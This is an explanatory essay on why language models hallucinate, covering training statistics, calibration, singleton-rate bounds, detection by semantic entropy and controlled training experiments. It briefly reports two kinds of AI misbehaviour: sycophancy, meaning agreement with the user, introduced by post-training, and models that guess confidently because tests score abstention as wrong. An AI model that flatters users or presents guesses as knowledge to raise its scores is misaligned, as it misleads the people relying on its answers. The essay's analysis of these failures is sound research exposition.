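# Why language models hallucinate, and how to detect it: training statistics, calibration, detection methods and retrieval

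## What a hallucination is and how a language model comes to write one

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next pieces. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models. Some of what they write is false but reads as well as the rest, such as a legal precedent that no court set or the title of a dissertation that nobody wrote. Researchers call a plausible statement by a language model a hallucination if it is false or if the model's source text does not support it. The word is a loose metaphor, since the process does not resemble human hallucination.

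### How a model produces text

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words; a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. Each token gets a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$\hat{p}(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_i \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower the cross-entropy loss,

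$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log \hat{p}(x)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ the model's approximation to it. In words: look at what the text actually contained, take the probability the model gave it, and charge the negative logarithm. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one that it gave 0.01 costs 4.61. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Perplexity expresses the same thing in friendlier units, as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If every token in a passage had probability 0.25, the passage has a perplexity of 4, as though the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

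Nothing in that formula measures whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no true/false labels, only examples of fluent language. Take a person whose birthday the text never mentions, and suppose for simplicity that birthdays fall evenly over the year and that a date is a single token. A model that gives each of the 365 dates an equal share of probability after "was born on" has an average loss of 5.90. A model that puts half its probability on one date and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 6.57. So training favours an even spread when the model has no evidence for any particular date. It also favours dates over other continuations, because dates follow those words in the training text. "I don't know" gets only as much probability as it has in the training text at that point, which is presumably close to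 none in biographies and obituaries. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified setting that some errors on one-off facts are unavoidable even if the training text contains no errors.

Once the model has its probabilities, the system usually draws a token at random in proportion to them, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The system raises each one to the power $1/T$ and rescales them so that they again add up to one. Two candidate tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities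 add up to at least a chosen cut-off, such as 0.95. The settings tested in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) give a sense of the usual range: greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, with cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.95.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example dialogues, human preferences or rewards. This removes many errors, including common misconceptions, but it can also introduce new faults. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Post-training also makes the model follow the training text less closely, so the argument from cross-entropy, which applies directly to a base model,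 applies to an assistant only to the extent that post-training has preserved the base model's behaviour. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference (the stage at which the model writes), and they allow that an error may involve more than one of them.

### False, unfaithful, or both

Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a supplied text, such as an article to summarise. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the FDA rejected the vaccine is neither factual nor faithful. If the summary adds that the FDA is an agency of the United States government, the addition is factual but unfaithful,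 because the article does not include it. If the article misprints the year and the summary repeats the error, the summary is faithful but not factual.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines the difference formally, writing $R \models c$ when a reference text $R$ gives sufficient evidence for a claim $c$. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim for which $R \not\models c$. Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination if it contains a claim that either contradicts the reference ($R \models \neg c$) or is checkable and untrue. The harmless remark about the FDA is a hallucination only under the faithfulness criterion. Oddly, a model that corrects a mistake in its source counts as hallucinating under both, because contradicting the reference is enough to meet the factual criterion.

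Two older terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, partly overlap with these. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that nobody can verify against it. Other papers use "extrinsic" differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses it for output that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. The remark about the FDA is an extrinsic hallucination under the first definition but not an error under the third. A published rate of extrinsic hallucination therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the labellers used.

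Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means, partly because its meaning has widened. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that the word first referred to text that departed from a given source and later came to include false claims about the world. Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged mistake counts. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, although 23 of the 24 first authors who answered a survey said that expressed uncertainty should be distinguished from hallucination.

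"Confabulation" is more confusing because two current definitions conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). In their example, a model given identical instructions and asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data. Kim and colleagues use the term for errors that persist whatever the phrasing, instruction or decoding setting, as long as the model never expresses uncertainty. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion".

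Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, but they define "confabulation" differently. The sotorasib error is a confabulation by Farquhar's definition but a semantic illusion by Kim's. A misconception that the model repeats under every wording is a confabulation only by Kim's definition. Farquhar's definition is older and still in use, and it is the safer one to assume when a writer gives none. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, also uses the word for answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated samples.

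### A wrong birthday and three senses of "random"

On 11 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." They asked three times and got 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are real dates in the requested format, but they are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model gave a date each time, although the prompt asked for one only if it knew the answer.

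The debate over whether errors like this are random or follow a pattern combines at least three issues: which questions the model gets wrong, which wrong answers it gives, and whether it gives the same wrong answer when asked again.

Which questions a model gets wrong is fairly predictable. In their later *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely err on Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries, which appear often in training text. Errors are more likely on details that appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. No rule connects a person to a date of birth, so a model can't learn one person's birthday from a million others. Spelling is different because its regularities carry over from one word to another. Someone who knew what the training text contained could make a fair guess at where a base model would fail, but couldn't say which false date it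 would produce.

The wrong answers also clearly show that the models had learned from training what kind of answer fits each question. DeepSeek-V3 answered with a valid calendar date. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three invented plausible computer science titles. GPT-4o dated the thesis to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek's model to 2005 at Harvard and Meta's Llama to 2007 at MIT. The correct year was 2001.

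It is harder to tell from three tries whether the model was also more likely to give particular dates. The 1 January answer looks suspicious, since people often enter that date in forms as a placeholder. If all dates were equally likely, it would turn up at least once in three draws less than 1% of the time. But Christmas Day or 29 February would have looked just as telling, so that low probability is weaker evidence than it seems. Getting three different dates is evidence against one date being much more likely than the rest. A model that gave one date with a probability of 90% would produce three different dates less than 3% of the time. If that probability were 50%, it would do so about half the time, so a fairly lopsided distribution remains possible.

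Here the date changed every time, which fits Farquhar's sense of confabulation. It also fits Kim's if no rewording would ever have brought out the right date or an admission of uncertainty. But whether a wrong answer repeats depends on the decoding as well as on the model. Suppose, again treating a date as one token, that a model gives 3 July a probability of 2% and every other date less. At a temperature of 1, it will name 3 July about once in fifty tries. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), it will name 3 July every time, even though its probabilities are the same and it has no more information about the person. An engineer who tests at temperature zero therefore learns very little from getting the same answer every time.

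Other errors recur even when the system samples its answers. In ten independent trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered only "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, so at least one of those wrong answers appeared five or more times. Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a poor model for the task. The model processes text as tokens, which don't list each letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. Misconceptions copied from the training text can recur just as consistently.

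So a false birthday can be a random draw from a patterned distribution that the model learned from its training text, and gaps in that text help shape the distribution. Asking the model the same question several times will expose a date that changes between answers, but it will miss a misconception that the model repeats.

Newer systems than DeepSeek-V3 have made the same kind of mistake. On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. The answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". According to the article, PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. The answers show how plausible inventions vary between models, but not whether any one model would have repeated its own.

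All of these models had been through post-training, which is supposed to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The examples are consistent with that explanation but cannot establish it, because a model would produce the same dates if post-training had simply failed to teach it the limits of its information.

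### Calibration and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the statements to which it gives 70% confidence are true. Base models are often well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards, according to OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

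A calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and names one, it will be right about once in 365 tries, as its probabilities imply. The reader sees only the answer, such as "03-07", and not the 1/365 probability the model gave it. Low perplexity doesn't help the reader either, because it shows only that the model gives the text high probability, and a false date can be as probable under the model as a true one.

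A detector tries to recover the missing warning by scoring how suspect each answer is. Its performance is usually reported as AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers to one question vary in meaning, and reported an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of tasks and models. Those models are now several generations old. The test counted wrong answers of every kind, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so the figure probably understates how well the method finds confabulations. AUROC does not measure how many true answers a detector will flag at the chosen threshold.

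## Estimating from the training data how many false statements to expect

A base model with no evidence about a person's birthday will still name a date, and the date will nearly always be wrong. The number of these errors depends on how often the model has to write about facts missing from its training text. Missing facts cannot be counted directly, but researchers can estimate how common they are by counting the facts that appear in the text exactly once.

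### Counting what the text left out

Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the missing mass $M$, which is the probability that, after $N$ draws from a distribution, the next draw will be something that has not come up before. The Good-Turing estimate of $M$ is the share of the $N$ observations that occur exactly once. If a sample contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further mentions should concern people whose birthdays are not in the sample.

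To see why, take one of the 1,000 mentions out at random and pretend that it has just arrived. It is new to the other 999 exactly when it was a singleton, which has a probability of 200/1,000. A sample of 999 leaves out slightly more than a sample of 1,000, so the estimate runs a little high, but on average by no more than $1/N$. Luck adds a further error in any single sample. In the supplement to their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for every distribution. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate $GT$ satisfies

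$$|M - GT| \le \frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

At 99% confidence the margin is about 0.19 for a thousand observations and 0.006 for a million.

The estimate is a share of mentions, not of people. If the training data contains ten mentions of birthdays, eight of Einstein's and one each of two strangers', the singleton rate is 2/10, even though two of the three people are mentioned only once.

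The guarantee also assumes independent draws, but real training text isn't independent, because newspapers copy each other and developers remove duplicates before training. If five papers print the same obituary and the developer keeps one copy, a fact that appeared five times becomes a singleton. The estimate then applies to the cleaned text, and counting singletons before cleaning would give a lower figure.

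### From unseen facts to false ones

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. Their running example is the claim that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. No rule lets a reader work out whether she did. They call such a claim a factoid, whether true or false, and a true one that occurs exactly once in the training text a monofact.

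Their setting is deliberately favorable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one factoid, the documents are drawn independently, and the model generates text without a prompt, so a misleading prompt can't cause errors. They also assume that false factoids far outnumber true ones and that, given the training text, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true.

Now suppose that 20% of the factoids in the text are monofacts. By Good-Turing, about 20% of the factoids in fresh text of the same kind would be new. A calibrated model, in the sense that Kalai and Vempala use, gives groups of factoids about the same total probability as they have in real text. It therefore spends at least about 20% of its output on factoids that were not in its training text. It has no way to pick out the true ones among these, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that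 20% is hallucination. With 99% probability over the training data,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false factoids, and $n$ is the number of documents.

With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007. The term before it is negligible for lunches and citations, because the false combinations far outnumber the true ones. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so that term is $300/364$, or about 0.82. Unless more than 82% of birthday mentions were monofacts, this version of the bound would guarantee nothing about birthdays, although they have since become the standard illustration of the idea.

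Kalai and Vempala show that no proof could give a much higher bound. They describe an algorithm that memorises the facts in its training data, repeats them most of the time, and produces a random unseen factoid at a rate equal to $\widehat{MF}$. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

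The paper measures calibration on meanings because calibration on words is too easy to achieve. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are well calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish. Calibration on meanings is hard to measure in a real model, however, because every fact can be phrased in an enormous number of ways. The paper also acknowledges that hallucination might be less likely than its bound implies, because real documents contain many facts each, unlike those in its simplified setting.

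### Writing statements and judging them

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai, Vempala and colleagues took a more general approach. They compared writing statements with classifying given statements as valid or false. Researchers already had a well-developed theory of why classifiers make mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues applied this theory to writing statements.

Let the plausible statements consist of a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The training distribution $p$ gives no probability to errors. The model $\hat p$ may give them some, and its error rate is $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements drawn from $p$ and the other half are errors, each as likely as any other. The model can take the quiz without further training, by marking a statement $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and as false otherwise. The cut-off is a natural one.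 If the model's probabilities were right, $x$ would turn up as a valid item with probability $\hat p(x)/2$ and as an error with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so the rule simply picks whichever is larger. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of quiz items that the rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then for every model

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

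where $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$ and $A$ is the set of statements above the cut-off. In words, $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model produces a statement from $A$ and how often real text does.

The proof takes three steps. Let $B$ be the statements at or below the cut-off.

1. Look at the errors in $A$, which the rule wrongly marks as valid. Each one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz. The model also writes each one with probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. So these statements add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
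2. Look at the valid statements in $B$, which the rule wrongly marks as false. They make up $p(B)/2$ of the quiz. The model's own probability for $B$ is at least $p(B) - \delta$. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and none has more than $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$, falls on errors.
3. Add the two parts. Twice the quiz mistakes, less the two corrections, is at most the model's error rate.

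The bound is close to the actual error rate in a small example with 100 people who come up equally often. The training text gives the birthdays of 80 and only the names of the other 20. There are 100 true birthday statements and 36,400 false ones. A model repeats the 80 known dates with the right frequency and spreads the remaining fifth of its probability evenly over all the dates for the other 20 people. Each of those statements gets 1/36,500, just below the cut-off of 1/36,400. The rule therefore marks the 20 unseen true birthdays as false, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ 0.10. The model gives $A$ a probability of 0.8, as real text does, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $0.20 - 0.003 = 0.197$, and the actual error rate is 0.199.

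Some models never hallucinate, and this does not contradict the bound. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Lecture 9*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, list a perfect copy of $p$, a model that always answers "I don't know", and a model that repeats random valid statements from its training data. The perfect copy makes almost no mistakes on the quiz, so the bound does not require it to hallucinate. The model that always abstains has a $\delta$ close to 1 unless abstentions are very common in the training text.

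A model that repeats its training data has a $\delta$ of zero, the value given in the notes, only if the data contain every valid statement. In the example they contain 80 of 100. A model that repeats just those 80 has $\hat p(A) = 1$ against $p(A) = 0.8$, so its $\delta$ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. If the training text never abstains, a model that answers correctly about the 80 people and says "I don't know" about the rest also has a $\delta$ of 0.2. It counts as miscalibrated, although one would want an assistant to behave this way. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence in the *Nature* article, writing that models should be poorly calibrated after alignment.

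### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound would be of little interest if ordinary training produced a large $\delta$. There is a short argument that it does not. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything again adds up to one. The cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr).$$

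The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, whose absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change of $s$ in one direction or the other lowers the loss, so training has not yet minimized it.

Suppose a model gives $A$ a probability of 0.9, but its probability in real text is 0.8. Multiplying the probabilities in $A$ by 4/9 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the probability of $A$ to 0.8 and reduces the loss by 0.044. Pretraining is designed to find improvements like this, and this is one of the simplest, though the model must be flexible enough to make the adjustment at least approximately.

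The condition is weak because it concerns a single cut-off. A base model can have a small $\delta$ and still be badly calibrated elsewhere, and a model that gives every statement the same probability meets the condition without having learned anything.

The formula uses the loss over the whole distribution $p$, but training uses only a finite sample of it. A model that had memorised its sample would have an excellent training loss and, as the example showed, a large $\delta$. The argument therefore applies to models that fit new text about as well as their training text. The preprint suggests measuring $\delta$ by comparing how often training samples and the model's own outputs exceed the cut-off. A memorising model would pass that test perfectly, so an auditor should use text that the developer kept out of training in place of the training samples.

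Post-training pursues other goals than cross-entropy, so nothing in this argument keeps $\delta$ small afterwards.

### Arbitrary facts, with numbers

To relate quiz mistakes to a quantity that can be counted, Kalai and colleagues return to facts without a pattern. Each question $c$ appears with probability $\mu(c)$ and has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently for each question. In the training text, the question is followed by that answer with probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise by "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the number $N$ of training examples.

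The proof turns on a neat observation. If the text never answers a question, the model's output cannot depend on the answer. One can therefore imagine nature choosing the answer after training is over. Whatever the model's probabilities are, the quiz rule then does no better than a coin toss on such a question, averaged over the possible answers. So $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at least about the missing mass, and Good-Turing puts the missing mass close to $\text{sr}$. Putting this into the bound gives, with at least 99% probability,

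$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 in the numerator is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

For birthdays, $|E_c|$ is 364 and the second term is 0.0055, a great improvement on the 0.82 of the older bound. The third term pays for the randomness of the sample, and it shrinks slowly. Kalai and colleagues also prove a companion result: an efficient algorithm exists that has a $\delta$ of zero and an error rate of at most $\text{sr} - \text{sr}/(\max_c|E_c|+1) + 13/\sqrt N$. With a singleton rate of 20%, the two results give these figures:

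| Training examples, N | Sampling term | Guaranteed error, before subtracting δ | Error that a calibrated model need not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

The popular summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors, is thus a limit for very large $N$. Here $N$ counts only examples of the kind in question, such as statements of birthdays, and not all the documents in the training set. The guaranteed minimum error rate is about $0.18 - \delta$ with 100 million such examples and about $0.08 - \delta$ with a million. Below roughly 330,000 there is no guarantee. The weaker guarantee doesn't mean that models trained on less text make fewer errors. The constants in the proof are loose, and the expected rate is still close to 20%. The singleton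 rate itself is the better forecast, and the bound is useful only where a guarantee matters.

In this model, putting more "I don't know" into the training text does not solve the problem, at least for a system that samples from its learned probabilities. If "I don't know" is the answer to 1% of the questions about obscure birthdays in the text, the base model learns to say so 1% of the time and invents a date the other 99%.

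The decoding method can change how many false statements a model makes. If each answer were a single token, with a probability of about 0.27% for every date and 1% for abstention, greedy decoding would always abstain. The bound does not cover greedy decoding, because it does not sample from the calibrated probabilities. Real models write a date in several tokens, and many dates share their first one, so greedy decoding will not reliably make them abstain.

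Two more conditions limit how well a developer can predict errors from the singleton rate. First, the error rate is an average over questions as they occur in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, they will see more errors than the singleton rate suggests, and a product that mostly answers questions about celebrities will produce fewer. Second, the developer has to be able to count the facts that appear only once. Most people who build on a commercial model cannot see its training data, and even those who can would have to recognise the same fact in different wordings, whereas the theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way.

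For most users, the theory helps identify which kinds of question are likely to get false answers. The singleton rate for country capitals is about zero, so the bound does not imply any errors there. The bound matters for dates that appear in a single obituary, and in their *Nature* article Kalai and colleagues expect the same of details in the minutes of a town meeting. More training text does not necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections that follow a power law, a constant fraction of the items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

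### Errors that the singleton rate misses

References to books and articles do not fit this pattern. Authors list their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so most titles appear repeatedly and the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a lower bound, so a low singleton rate does not guarantee few hallucinations.

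Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault lies in how a neural network stores titles, since a plain database built from the same training text would be more reliable. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity as the cause, because even a model with more parameters than there are articles has to use them for everything else too. The papers report no measurements for either explanation, so both are best read as conjectures.

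Errors from a poor model fit into the same framework. If no setting of the model's parameters yields a good quiz-taker, then every setting yields a model that makes errors. Let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest quiz error that any model of a given type can reach, with any cut-off. For questions with exactly one right answer among $C$ choices and no option to abstain,

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt},$$

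without any correction for calibration. The example in both versions of the paper is a trigram model that has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only the two words "out of", so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. Its quiz error is one half, and with $C = 2$ its error rate is at least one half. More text would not help at all, while a longer context would cure the fault completely. The miscounted letters in DEEPSEEK are a modern relative.

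The preprint lists three more causes. The *Nature* version keeps the theorems but renumbers them (the one on arbitrary facts changes from Theorem 2 to Theorem 3), and it omits the passages on computational hardness and distribution shift.

A question is computationally hard when its answer follows from the question but no feasible computation can find it. Kalai and colleagues imagine training text full of questions like "What is the decryption of $h$?", each with its correct answer. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can tell correct message-ciphertext pairs from false ones much better than chance. The quiz error is then close to one half, and a calibrated model gives a wrong decryption nearly every time. Unlike with birthdays, even billions of correct examples in the training text would not make the next question easier.

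Distribution shift occurs when users ask questions unlike those in the training text. The preprint's example is "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A model trained on many ordinary comparisons of feathers and lead, but few of this trick form, may answer "lead". The theorems do not cover such cases because they assume that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.

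False training text is the most obvious cause, but the theorems assume that the text contains no errors, to show that false text is not the whole explanation. Real error rates should be higher because of false text. Post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, since people can recognise them and correct the model, but it cannot supply a fact that nobody wrote down, such as a person's birthday.

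### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that language models cannot avoid hallucination entirely. One argument for such a limit relies only on the fact that a model is a computer program. For any program that answers every question, we can define a task in which the right answer to each question differs from the program's answer, so the program gets every question wrong.

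The construction is sound, but it produces a task designed to defeat one particular program, so it doesn't show how often that program fails on questions people ask. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) similarly reply that developers can make the errors rare even if they cannot eliminate them. Kalai and Vempala argue more simply that any model that gives every possible text some probability will hallucinate with some probability, which doesn't matter if that probability is tiny.

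Two other theoretical papers, *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025), study models that must produce valid new statements after seeing examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

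That constraint matters for a system that has to produce every true statement, but much less for one that answers questions. In the example of the 100 people, the model that repeats only the 80 known birthdays omits a fifth of the valid statements, and a user would gladly accept that to avoid ever reading an invented date.

Kalai and Vempala, who proved the lower bound, warn in their introduction against the common conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, although their title seems to invite it. Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", the preprint gives a counterexample: a system with a database of fixed questions and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala goes further and says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

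Even "inevitable for base models" is a little too strong. The preprint argues that a model that makes no errors must have a large $\delta$, but a perfect copy of $p$ makes no errors and has a $\delta$ of zero. The claim also requires that the model cannot learn some facts, either because the text left them out or because the model cannot represent or compute them. This is surely true of any base model trained on a finite sample of the world's text, so the missing premise is mainly a flaw in the argument and matters less in practice.

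The counterexample of a database with a calculator refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but it does not show how to build a system that answers as broadly as ChatGPT and never invents anything. The objection that a system that never invents anything would have to abstain too much remains open.

The theorems do not determine how much abstaining would be enough. In their idealised setting, a model could simply list the questions that the training text answers and abstain on all others. A neural network has no such list, and its parameters may represent a well-attested date and an invented one similarly or quite differently. Grading that no longer rewards guesses can help only if the model's probabilities, repeated answers or internal activations differ between the 80 people and the 20. No theorem about the training data guarantees such a difference, and only experiments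 on trained models can show how large it is.

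## Testing whether false answers follow the training data

The theorems link the share of facts that appear only once in the training text to a minimum average rate of false statements. They don't predict which false statement a model will produce or whether it will repeat it. To study these questions, some researchers write the training text themselves, so they know how often each fact occurs in it. Others question finished models, which are closer to the systems people use, but outsiders can seldom inspect the text those models were trained on.

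### Which questions a model gets wrong

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between one-off facts and false statements on training data that they controlled. They started with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the item before it. The data were film facts from the IMDb database, written as rows of six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A bigram model gives a row $x = (t_1, \dots, t_6)$ the probability

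$$g(x) = g(t_1)\prod_{i=1}^{5} g(t_{i+1} \mid t_i).$$

Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, drew 10,000 rows from the copies to train a model, and had the model generate 10,000 rows. They counted a generated row as a hallucination if it matched no fact in their full list. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly they copied the facts. As the monofact rate increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

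At a monofact rate of 100%, the models hallucinated only 50% of the time. The bound would require a well-calibrated model to hallucinate nearly all the time at that rate, so these models must have been badly calibrated. That is plausible, since a bigram model trained on 10,000 rows will repeat many of them far more often than they occur in the full distribution. Miao and Kearns also found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. They did not try to derive exact coefficients, which changed with the type of model and data, so the slope of one half can't be assumed to hold for other models.

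The film experiment also doesn't separate the effect of singletons from the effect of having more different facts, which may account for some of the rise. A training set of 10,000 rows contains at most 5,000 different facts if it has no singletons, but 10,000 if every fact is a singleton. A bigram model picks the year from the genre alone, so every additional drama gives it another year to attach to the wrong film.

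The second experiment used transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, all small and old by today's standards, on 10,000 invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. Again, fewer monofacts meant less hallucination, and the models also learned faster. Using invented people, with chance alone determining who appeared often, helped isolate the effect of frequency. Real people who appear often in ordinary text are also more famous, and other documents are more likely to confirm their details, so a study of real people can't easily separate these effects.

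Miao and Kearns then tried repeating some examples on purpose. They trained T5-Small on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%, normally for the first two thirds of the run and then with 5% of the examples repeated ten times each. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. But in the two GPT-2 models, which have the decoder-only design that current chatbots use, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages brought no improvement in any of the four models.

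Their explanation is that repetition makes the model miscalibrated while the monofact rate stays constant. The rate stays constant in the original sample, but not in the text the model trains on at the end. Out of 1,000 examples, about 276 are singletons. If 50 random examples appear ten times each, the 1,000 become 1,450, of which about 263, or 18%, are still singletons. The result therefore also fits the simpler explanation that the model hallucinated less because a smaller share of the examples it saw were singletons.

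It is also unclear how much the repetition would help a user. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination on biographies that the model wrote without being asked about a particular person. As they warn, a model could improve its score on this measure by writing more often about the people it had seen ten times. When they prompted the model for a specific fact, such as a named person's birthday, its error rate settled at about the level it had before the repetition, whereas without the repetition it kept falling.

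Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it hallucinate more. Miao and Kearns cite Kang and colleagues (2024) as finding that unfamiliar fine-tuning data increases hallucination, and Zucchet and colleagues (2025) as finding plateaus and spikes of wrong answers while models learn new facts. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on a company's documents should therefore also test it on questions those documents do not cover.

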